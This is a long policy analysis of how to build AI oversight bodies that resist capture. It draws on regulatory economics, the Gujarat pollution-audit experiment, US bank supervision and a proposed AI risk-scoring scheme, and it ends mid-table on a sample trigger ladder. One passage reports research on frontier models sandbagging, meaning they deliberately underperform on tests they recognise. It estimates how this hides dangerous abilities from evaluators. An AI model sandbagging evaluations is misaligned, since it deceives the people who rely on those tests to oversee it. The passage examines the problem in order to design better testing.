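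Britain separated testing from enforcement. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, examines models but has no regulatory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. A company has less to fear from showing a worrying result to an institute that cannot fine it, so the institute may learn things that a regulator would not. But the institute cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing or block the release of one that fails.

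Ministers can also change what the UK's AI Security Institute does without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. Many people would think that choice sensible, but a later minister could narrow the work again just as easily for a worse reason.

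## Funding, staffing and auditing without capture by the companies

Developers, as well as ministers, can weaken Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute relies on developers for access to their models, which gives them some influence over what it tests and how bluntly it reports, even if no developer asks for a favour.

A regulator can be captured without anybody breaking the law. The agency may depend on industry fees, and its staff may hope for industry jobs. After years of meetings with the same engineers, officials may also come to share the engineers' view of which risks are serious.

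### Why officials keep quiet

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out whether a regulated firm's costs are high or low. The agency sometimes finds proof that they are low, which it can hide but cannot forge. If the agency hides this proof, the legislature lets the firm keep more money than it needs, so the firm will spend up to that excess to keep the agency quiet.

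The same reasoning applies to an official who finds a fault in an AI model. Let *S* be what the developer saves if the fault stays secret. The developer can't safely pay a bribe, so it has to use disguised favours, such as a job later on, and each dollar of benefit to the official costs it *k* dollars. The official earns a reward *r* for reporting the fault. An official who stays silent faces a chance *q* that somebody exposes the silence, at a personal cost of *F*. Reporting is the better choice if

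r + qF ≥ S/k.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the fault would cost $30 million to fix and *k* is 10, so the developer can offer favours worth up to $3 million. If exposure would cost the official $5 million in lost earnings and there is no reward for reporting, the chance of exposure has to reach 60 per cent before the official is better off financially by being honest.

Laffont and Tirole concluded that the legislature should reward the agency for what it reveals and reduce what the firm gains from secrecy. An AI regulator could reduce that gain by giving developers time to repair a fault cheaply. If the repair then cost $12 million, a 24 per cent chance of exposure would be enough. But a developer that expects gentle treatment has less reason to prevent faults.

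Regulators can be captured without any exchange of favors, and higher pay or a longer ban on industry jobs would do little to prevent this. The law professor James Kwak, writing about the financial crisis, argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks before the crisis. Beim found a culture of deference, and one person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

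A regulator that agrees with a company may be right, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict. They should then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry sought this change and did enough to plausibly cause it. For example, if a regulator drops a safety test after developers complain, the complaint alone is weak evidence of capture, because the test may have been useless.

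### Who pays the regulator

Legislatures fund most agencies through annual budgets. Companies don't pay these agencies directly, but they can lobby the committee that sets the budget, and cutting a budget attracts less attention than repealing a law. An underfunded agency also has to rely on outsiders for expertise. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's original July version gave the new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including one on licensing evaluators. It also required developers' safety frameworks to draw on widely accepted industry practices. An office with a handful of staff would probably have copied much of its first rulebook from the companies.

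Industry fees can provide a steadier income, but they are dangerous if they give the companies paying them leverage over the regulator. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over goals such as review deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues' *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though agency officials disputed the data. AI developers, who compete to release models weeks apart, would probably press for tight deadlines too.

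Banks had more influence over the US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) because they could leave it. Congress created the agency in 1989, after a wave of failures among savings banks, or thrifts, and it relied on fees from the thrifts it supervised. A bank that disliked its regulator could change its charter and pay its fees to another. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in March 2007.

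Washington Mutual was the largest funder of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supplying 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to a Senate investigation. The agency's director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent" in an email. Washington Mutual had $307 billion in assets when it collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the OTS two years later.

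Fees were only one reason for the failure. Thrifts specialised in mortgages, so a housing crash would have ruined many of them under any supervisor. The regulator of national banks was also funded by fees, and it survived. The Office of Thrift Supervision differed because it got so much of its income from a few companies that could switch to another regulator, and its supervisors were lenient with them. An AI law that let developers choose among federal agencies, or among competing private regulators, would recreate that problem.

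The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requests its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap that Congress set by formula, so it depends on neither a yearly vote nor industry fees. A group of payday lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only be a law that authorises spending from a particular source for particular purposes. Congress could therefore fund an AI regulator in the same way.

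In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. Standing funding prevents a hostile committee from cutting off an agency's money by doing nothing, but it offers little protection against a majority that rewrites the formula or a president who appoints a director unwilling to ask for money. The law could deal with an unwilling director by making the payment automatic.

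A compulsory levy on all frontier developers looks like the best way to fund an AI regulator, provided the statute fixes the formula and no developer can reduce its bill by choosing another regulator. The sum involved is small. If developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise $100 million a year.

With so few companies paying, though, even this levy could make the regulator reluctant to act against them. Suppose one developer earns $40 billion of that revenue and therefore pays $40 million. Stopping all its sales for three months would cost the regulator $10 million, a tenth of its budget. Congress could remove this incentive to be lenient by basing the levy on average revenue over several earlier years and adding a reserve fund. Fines should go to the Treasury, because an agency that keeps them has a reason to look for violations when money is short.

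### Who works there

Officials who hope to work for a company they oversee might go easy on it. Or they might be strict, to show off knowledge that companies will pay for. Researchers have found support for both in finance.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators through published CVs. More of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which fits better with banks hiring people who understand demanding rules than with banks mainly rewarding leniency. But officials may then gain from making the rules complicated.

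Shive and Forster (2017) found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* that firms' measured risk fell in the quarters after they hired a former regulator. They found little sign that the firms and regulators had traded favours. However, a firm that had already decided to reduce its risk might hire a former regulator for help, so the hire may not have caused the fall.

Studies of individual decisions are more worrying. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts at credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms and companies that later employed them. An AI evaluator's job resembles a rating analyst's more than a bank supervisor's, because a few people judge a client's product using methods that outsiders can't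 easily check, and the client may pay more than any other employer they could work for.

Few public bodies can match that pay. The ordinary US federal pay scale has a maximum of $197,200 in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Congress already lets bank regulators pay above the federal scale, and an AI law could allow the same for an AI oversight body. At $500,000 each, 150 testers would cost $75 million a year, which the levy described above would cover.

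Cooling-off periods bar former officials from working for or lobbying certain employers for a set time, which makes it harder for a company to reward a favour with a job. American law already imposes one-year bans that stop senior officials from lobbying their old department and the lead examiner of a large bank from taking a job there. Such bans also deter recruits. A tester who could earn $1 million a year at a developer but only $300,000 elsewhere would lose $700,000 to a one-year ban. Spread over a four-year stint in government, that is $175,000 a year, nearly as much as the federal salary.

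Officials respond to restrictions on taking industry jobs after they leave government. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied restrictions that apply only to US officials paid above a threshold. In agencies with broad powers and close contact with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators appeared to accept lower pay to stay below the threshold, giving up around 5 per cent of what they could have earned. Revolving regulators in these agencies also issued fewer and less costly rules. A ban would be safer if it depended on what officials do, such as signing off a model, rather than on how much they earn.

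A rule that bars departing testers only from joining companies they have examined will soon bar a tester who rotates among six developers from all six. The regulator could pay departing testers during the ban, as some banks and hedge funds do for their own staff. Recruits from the companies bring conflicts of interest too. An engineer who still owns shares in a former employer generally can't take part in federal decisions that affect it, so the regulator might hire the best expert on a model and have to keep that person from working on it.

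Oversight bodies have few recruits to choose from outside industry. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from about 40 per cent in 2011. It therefore makes more sense to hire people who have worked in industry than to exclude them. The oversight body can keep them off their former employers' cases for a time and have people from other fields, such as aviation safety or infectious disease, question their conclusions.

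### Auditors in Gujarat

Current proposals would leave much of the checking to outside auditors, who face the same conflict of interest more acutely if the company they audit also hires them. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help.

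The existing system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 233 moved to the new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter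 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

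Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, and capping the few most extreme readings shrinks the estimated drop in pollution by about a third to a half.

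Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the package produced the results, because they introduced most of it together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though, which suggests that the bonus helped. The central pool was research money rather than an industry levy, so the experiment did not test whether plants would have fought a compulsory charge. Still, the results persuaded the regulator. In January 2015 it adopted random assignment and double-checking for environmental audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the research.

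### Assigning evaluators to AI developers

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would have hired its own evaluator, which would have had 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. Few developers would rehire an evaluator that had reported them. The bill's main safeguard was a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether evaluators were still independent of the industry.

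The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends competition among licensed evaluators. It argues that developers will avoid evaluators known for slow or incompetent work, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the licences of those that are biased or careless. Auditors in Gujarat faced both competition and the threat of losing their certificates. Competition drove fees below the cost of an honest audit, and auditors had little reason to fear losing their certificates as long as nobody repeated their measurements.

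Trahan's November revision would have the government assign evaluators to developers. Evaluators would then have no reason to please a developer in order to be rehired, but the revision leaves open who pays them, how much, and who checks the result. If developers could still negotiate the fee or offer the evaluator consulting work, they would keep some influence over the evaluator. The Gujarat design would pay evaluators a fixed fee from the levy and ban other business between them and the developers.

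Re-checks need to be more frequent in AI than they were in Gujarat. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each plant and inspectors repeated a random fifth of readings, they had about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of catching it at least once. At that rate, they would have only a 36 per cent chance of catching an evaluator that hid one finding at each of two AI developers. With so few developers, the regulator could repeat every important test. The Foundation for American Innovation wants a strong testing centre inside the federal government, which could do this work.

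But a second test helps only if both testers apply the same standard. Auditors in Gujarat compared each reading with a numerical limit, such as 30 milligrams per litre for one common measure of water pollution. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two honest evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a dishonest one could favour the company and claim it was a difference of opinion.

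Government assignment of evaluators also allows political misuse. An official who dislikes a developer could always assign it the harshest evaluator, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss an official who refuses to do so. Assigning evaluators by public lottery would prevent this. Developers should be able to object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor, but only for stated reasons, or they would use objections to remove strict evaluators. Evaluators would also need protection from losing their licence over an unwelcome finding, perhaps through a rule that it could be revoked only for repeated failure in re-checks or proven misconduct.

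Two other bills from December take different approaches. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use private evaluators, but as part of a full licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Developers would not choose their own auditors, but the evaluators would work alongside the developer's engineers every day, and Beim's interviewees thought bank examiners had lost their independence this way. The evaluators would need to rotate between companies and report to someone who works outside them.

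In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on how third-party organisations can assess AI systems and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow next year. A registry can keep out unqualified or openly conflicted firms, but Gujarat's false reports came from certified auditors. A company that can choose its auditor from the registry may still pick the most lenient one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also asked what standards California's registered auditors would inspect against.

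The White House accord will start before the other arrangements and has the fewest safeguards. On 3 December 2026, its six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the audits. Each company is to hire its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, but no regulator has power over the companies comparable to the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a plant's electricity.

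### How much influence AI companies already have

Before the current bills existed, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by steering attention towards some problems and away from others, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten pointed to influence over academic research and nine to companies' control of information. Seven thought officials deferred to companies because of the companies' status. The experts worried most about regulation that was missing, weak or aimed at the wrong goals. The interviews show where informed people expected capture, but they fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

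The companies have since spent far more on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, said it had raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's frontier AI law. By February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees, mainly for state races, according to The New York Times. Hashim and colleagues predict in their newsletter that AI money in the 2028 election will far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms.

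This spending is good evidence that companies are trying to influence the law, which is one part of what Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it does not show that they succeeded or that the public was harmed. The companies also disagree with each other. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so a strict law might please one large developer and a lenient law another. A legislator who wants to know whether a clause serves the public would do better to ask which developers could comply cheaply and which of their rivals could not than to ask whether "the industry" supports it.

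## When the body must act and when it may choose: lessons from bank supervision

An evaluator's report of a dangerous fault protects nobody until an official acts on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but could also wait after receiving an alarming report. Legislators can leave officials that choice, or they can write a trigger into the law that requires the regulator to take a specific step by a set deadline once a specified event occurs.

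Companies find it hard to lobby against a fixed trigger because the official cannot choose whether to act. But a trigger also fires on harmless cases and misses dangers that the drafters did not foresee. Discretion lets officials distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones, but it also invites favouritism and what bank supervisors call forbearance, the choice not to act on a known problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator receives 100 warnings, of which 20 point to real dangers. Society loses 50 more when officials ignore a real danger than when they deal with it, and loses 5 when they restrict a sound model. A rule that requires a restriction after every warning leads to a loss of 80 × 5 = 400 on sound models. Officials who can tell the cases apart avoid that loss, but if they ignore a share *f* of the real dangers, society loses 20 × 50 × *f* = 1,000*f*. The rule is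 better when *f* is above 40 per cent. If the rule requires only an extra test, with a loss of 1 per sound model, that threshold falls to 8 per cent. If it requires a shutdown, with a loss of 12, the threshold rises to 96 per cent.

This suggests making the less burdensome steps automatic and leaving more judgement over the heavier ones. Where to draw the line depends on how often supervisors fail to act on real problems, and bank supervision offers decades of evidence on that.

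### Whether stronger supervisors do better

Countries with powerful bank supervisors do not appear to have better banks, which makes wide discretion harder to defend. Barth, Caprio and Levine, in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, compared the rules in 107 countries with how developed, efficient and stable each country's banks were. Their results, which they called tentative, gave little support for relying heavily on direct official supervision. Policies that forced banks to publish accurate information and gave private investors reasons to watch them seemed to work best.

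*Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005) examines whether powerful supervisors make lending more honest. It uses a 1999 survey in which more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries rated the corruption of bank officials as an obstacle to their business, from 1 (none) to 4 (major). The paper compares these ratings with two indexes. The first combines 14 measures of supervisors' powers, such as the power to replace a bank's managers or stop its dividends. The second combines nine features that help outsiders monitor a bank, such as compulsory audits and directors' legal liability for false statements.

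A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of supervisory power raised the chance that a firm called corruption a major obstacle from 6.8 to 9.2 per cent. The same move in outside monitoring cut it from 11.1 to 4.9 per cent. Both estimates account for differences among the firms, such as size and ownership, and among the countries' economies.

Countries with weak courts and corrupt governments tend to have more powerful bank supervisors, and when Beck and colleagues controlled for either, the link between supervisory power and corrupt lending was no longer statistically significant. More power did not significantly reduce corrupt lending even in the best-governed countries, but the test covered only 37 countries and used closely related measures, so it could not show whether good institutions remove the harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Bank Supervision and Corporate Finance* (2003),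 found that a supervisor's power did less harm when the supervisor was independent of both the government and the banks.

The indexes are also crude. Among the 37 countries, the United States scored highest on supervisory power and Singapore lowest, and neither has a reputation for corrupt bank lending. Barth and colleagues later expanded their work into a book. The Minneapolis Fed's review of it, *Rethinking Bank Regulation*, points out that a corrupt government may cause banking crises and also choose a bad system of supervision. Crises and bad supervision would then occur together even if supervision had no effect.

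The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that more power automatically improves supervision, but it does not show that power does harm. The research supports disclosure more strongly, though this finding would probably apply only partly to AI. A bank's creditors have a reason to read its accounts because they lose money if it fails, whereas most people a dangerous model could hurt have not lent money to its developer and have no contract with it.

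### Two examiners for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) tests whether two officials in the United States with the same rulebook would treat the same company alike, which comparisons between countries cannot show. Each state-chartered bank has a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To reduce paperwork, the two have taken turns examining the bank since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. They alternate on a fixed schedule regardless of the bank's condition, so a steady difference between state and federal ratings must come from the examiners.

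Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners issued 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. Federal and state examiners differed most in their ratings of management, which leave the most room for judgement.

Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, and they held more capital. Some began adjusting their books before the federal team arrived. A legislature that ties a trigger to a company's reported numbers should expect those numbers to depend partly on who checks them.

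Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and trained staff. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped for industry jobs. The leniency seems to have been harmful, because states with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. That evidence is weaker, since banks were not assigned to states on a fixed schedule, as they were to federal and state examiners. The study also covers mostly small banks that already had good ratings, so its findings may not apply to very large banks.

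An AI regulator would face the same temptation on a larger scale, because halting a popular model hurts customers and workers at once. *Inconsistent Regulators* also reports that supervision was stricter before the rotation began, when a state-chartered bank faced both examiners in every period. If state and federal officials both oversee AI developers, they will probably achieve more by acting at the same time than by taking turns.

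### What forbearance cost in the 1980s

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, made long mortgages at fixed interest rates and funded them with short-term deposits. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. The fund that insured their deposits had too little money to cover the cost of closing them all. Regulators lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 to 3 per cent, allowed accounting methods that hid losses, and waited for rates to fall.

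Waiting was dangerous because it encouraged the owners to gamble. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thrift has assets worth $95 million and owes its depositors $100 million. Closing it today costs the insurer $5 million and leaves the owner with nothing. If it stays open, the owner can put everything into property ventures that have a 30 per cent chance of raising the assets to $120 million and a 70 per cent chance of cutting them to $75 million. The owner's expected gain is 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million, while the insurer's expected loss is 0.7 × $25 million = $17.5 million. A supervisor who would rather not announce a failure has a similar reason to allow the gamble, since there is a 30 per cent chance that the thrift will become solvent again.

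Political pressure made some cases worse. In April 1987, five senators who had received campaign money from Charles Keating, the owner of Lincoln Savings, met the thrift's regulators. The following month, examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln. Their head office in Washington took the case away and left the thrift open until April 1989. Its failure cost the public roughly $3 billion. Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 thrifts failed, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.

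Supervisors of ordinary banks had also been slow. *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it examined, or 51 per cent. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with managers, which often left problems unsolved. The 51 per cent figure is above the 40 per cent break-even point in the opening example, but the comparison is loose because acting too gently is not the same as ignoring a danger.

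### The rules of 1991

Congress responded with prompt corrective action. It is based on a bank's capital, which is what would remain of its assets after it paid its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of debts has $8 of capital and can lose $8 before its depositors are at risk. The main ratio compares capital with assets weighted by risk, so a safe government bond counts for less than a loan to a builder. The thresholds below come from the OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rule for nationally chartered banks, and most of the consequences come from the U.S. Code.

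| Category | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalised | Total capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets | No dividend that would take the bank below the minimum |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 per cent | A recovery plan, generally within 45 days; no growth, acquisitions or new branches without an approved plan, with narrow exceptions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 per cent | The regulator must take at least one further step, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss its managers |
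| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity (a strict measure of capital) of 2 per cent of total assets or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

Several of these consequences take effect without an official's decision. The ban on growth applies to an undercapitalised bank even if a lobbyist persuades the regulator to do nothing. The regulator also has deadlines, and must generally rule on a recovery plan within 60 days.

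Officials keep limited discretion. If a bank has enough capital but is badly run, the regulator can treat it as if it were one capital category lower, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. The regulator cannot use this power to push a bank into the lowest category, which leads to closure. A hostile official can therefore subject a bank to tighter restrictions but cannot shut it down on a judgement about its management.

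### What later reviews found

The rules were little used until the financial crisis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) then reported on them in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, which the rules were supposed to protect. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from the 25 banks that failed without going through the process the rules set out. Of the 299 banks that did not fail, only 30 were still open and in reasonable health when the period ended.

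The main problem was that capital falls late. Bad management leads to bad loans, which reduce capital only when borrowers stop paying and the bank admits it. GAO had already described capital as a lagging indicator in 2007. In the crisis, nearly half of the failed banks that went through the process had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO found that other measures, including the quality of a bank's loans and how easily it could raise cash, helped predict failure.

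Supervisors could have acted before capital fell, and they often knew they should. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. Yet GAO found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank reached the capital trigger or closed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, was more positive. It found that regulators had generally applied the capital rules as the law required. This helped to stop failing banks from gambling their way out of trouble and limited forbearance towards them, both of which had been common in the 1980s. A severe recession would have ruined many of the banks under any rules, and nobody can say how much larger the losses would have been without the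 capital rules. On this evidence, the triggers controlled officials fairly well once they took effect, but they took effect too late to save most of the banks.

The inspectors general also looked at a separate part of the 1991 law, which lets regulators demand a correction plan from a bank that has enough capital but poor management. Most regulators rarely used it, preferring other tools they considered more flexible.

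### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It was in the highest capital category, so the rules on prompt corrective action required no intervention. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and accounting rules let it leave about $15 billion of those losses out of its capital ratio. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, and they were on course to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

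That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, which its vice chair, Michael Barr, had led. The bank's assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable it had become. But when it failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as its peers. In 2022 the supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would commit the bank to repairing its risk management. More than seven months later, they had still not delivered it.

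Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Delaying action didn't require a senator to intervene for the bank, because each extra month of evidence-gathering looked reasonable by itself. Meanwhile, when the bank's model showed that rising rates would hurt it too much, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which improved its numbers without reducing its risk.

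A deadline for acting on the warnings might have helped more than a better capital ratio. If the law had required supervisors to escalate any serious warning left open for six months, or to explain publicly why they had not, a senior official would have had to sign the explanation.

### What could trigger action against an AI developer

A missed report is the easiest trigger to administer because anyone can see that a filing is late, and no official has to judge how dangerous the model is. But developers that file on time can also be dangerous, and this trigger does not cover them.

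Safety incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, show that something has gone wrong, but an oversight body can act on them only after they happen and only if somebody notices. Tests for dangerous abilities are the least reliable trigger, but they are also the most attractive one for severe risks because they can give a warning before any harm occurs.

None of these measures can yet do for AI what a capital ratio does for a bank. Unlike a test score, capital absorbs losses as well as measuring safety. Banks also count capital in money under shared accounting rules. And GAO could check which warning signs mattered against 295 bank failures that occurred in under five years. AI has no comparable list of catastrophes, so nobody knows which score should correspond to an 8 per cent capital ratio.

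Models that recognise tests weaken the measure further. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which frontier models deliberately underperformed on tests they recognised (sandbagging). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches a dangerous ability 90 per cent of the time when the model does its best. If the model recognises the test and hides the ability in 60 per cent of runs, the detection rate falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent. Five independent runs would raise it to 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89 per cent. But if some feature of the test always lets the model recognise it, repeating the test does not help, and the evaluator needs a different one.

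A model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's assumption that regulators can conceal evidence but cannot forge it. A law could therefore let a bad test result tighten controls automatically, but it should require an official's judgement before a good result loosens them.

### A proposal borrowed from banking

Mehta's paper, published in July 2026, tries to develop the missing measures. Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a financial system, such as many banks holding the same bad asset. Mehta sees a similar risk in AI, where one method of defeating safeguards might work on several companies' models. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, which face less regulation than released products. Developers and outside testers would send structured reports to a government coordinator, and three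 scores would determine how strict each model's controls should be.

The first score estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

Here *C* is the compute used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The second score counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to independent testers with full access. The third score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

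Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15. Its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed too little for a precise estimate, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. Imposing tighter controls on developers that withhold information is the best idea in the proposal.

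The model also falls short on testing. Experts have spent 1,680 hours testing it, but the developer's own staff did 1,200 of those hours, each of which counts as only 0.3 of an hour. The weighted total is 588, and the strictest tier requires 1,000. Its safety behaviour scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer would have to cut the model's access to production software, stop adding users and tools, and pay for independent evaluation.

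Developers could easily satisfy the scores without making anything safer. To close the gap of 412 weighted hours, the developer could log 1,373 more hours of internal testing, which ten employees could do in three and a half weeks. Mehta suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work, but somebody would have to decide which hours count as repeats.

Measuring autonomy against the industry's leader causes a more serious problem. If a competitor deployed a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the autonomy score of the model in Mehta's example would fall by half, and its cautious ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The model would leave the strictest tier even though it had not changed and the industry as a whole had become more dangerous. A fixed scale that officials revised at set intervals would avoid this.

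Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks did. Banks' own risk models tended to make their assets look safe, so under the latest international rules, a bank that uses its own model can't count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. By analogy, an AI developer would publish its own ECAR and one calculated from a standard table, and auditors could investigate a large gap.

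The paper acknowledges that AI differs from banking in ways that limit the comparison. No accounting identity ties an AI model's scores together, and investors do not continually reprice a developer's risk. AI abilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last for years. If a dangerous model spreads, there is no equivalent of a central bank's emergency lending. Officials could also trust precise-looking scores that rest on guesses. To reduce that risk, Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and treating the scores as something to test. The paper reports no experiments, so for now the proposal is a list of things to measure.

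Even with poor measures, the coordinator could still be required to respond publicly and give reasons when an index of industry-wide progress rises quickly, while remaining free to decide whether to tighten controls. Bank regulators use a similar arrangement, called guided discretion, to decide how much extra capital banks need during a credit boom. Guided discretion would also have suited the warnings at Silicon Valley Bank.

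### A sample ladder

The ladder below is illustrative and does not come from any bill. Its numbers are guesses that would need correcting after a pilot. The milder steps are automatic, but the oversight body decides whether to order a shutdown and must explain its decision. The ladder does not cover emergencies such as an attack in progress, which call for an emergency order.

| Step | Trigger | What the developer must do | What the regulator must do |
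|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Late report | A required filing is 7 days late | Add no new customers until it files | Publish the lapse within 2 days |
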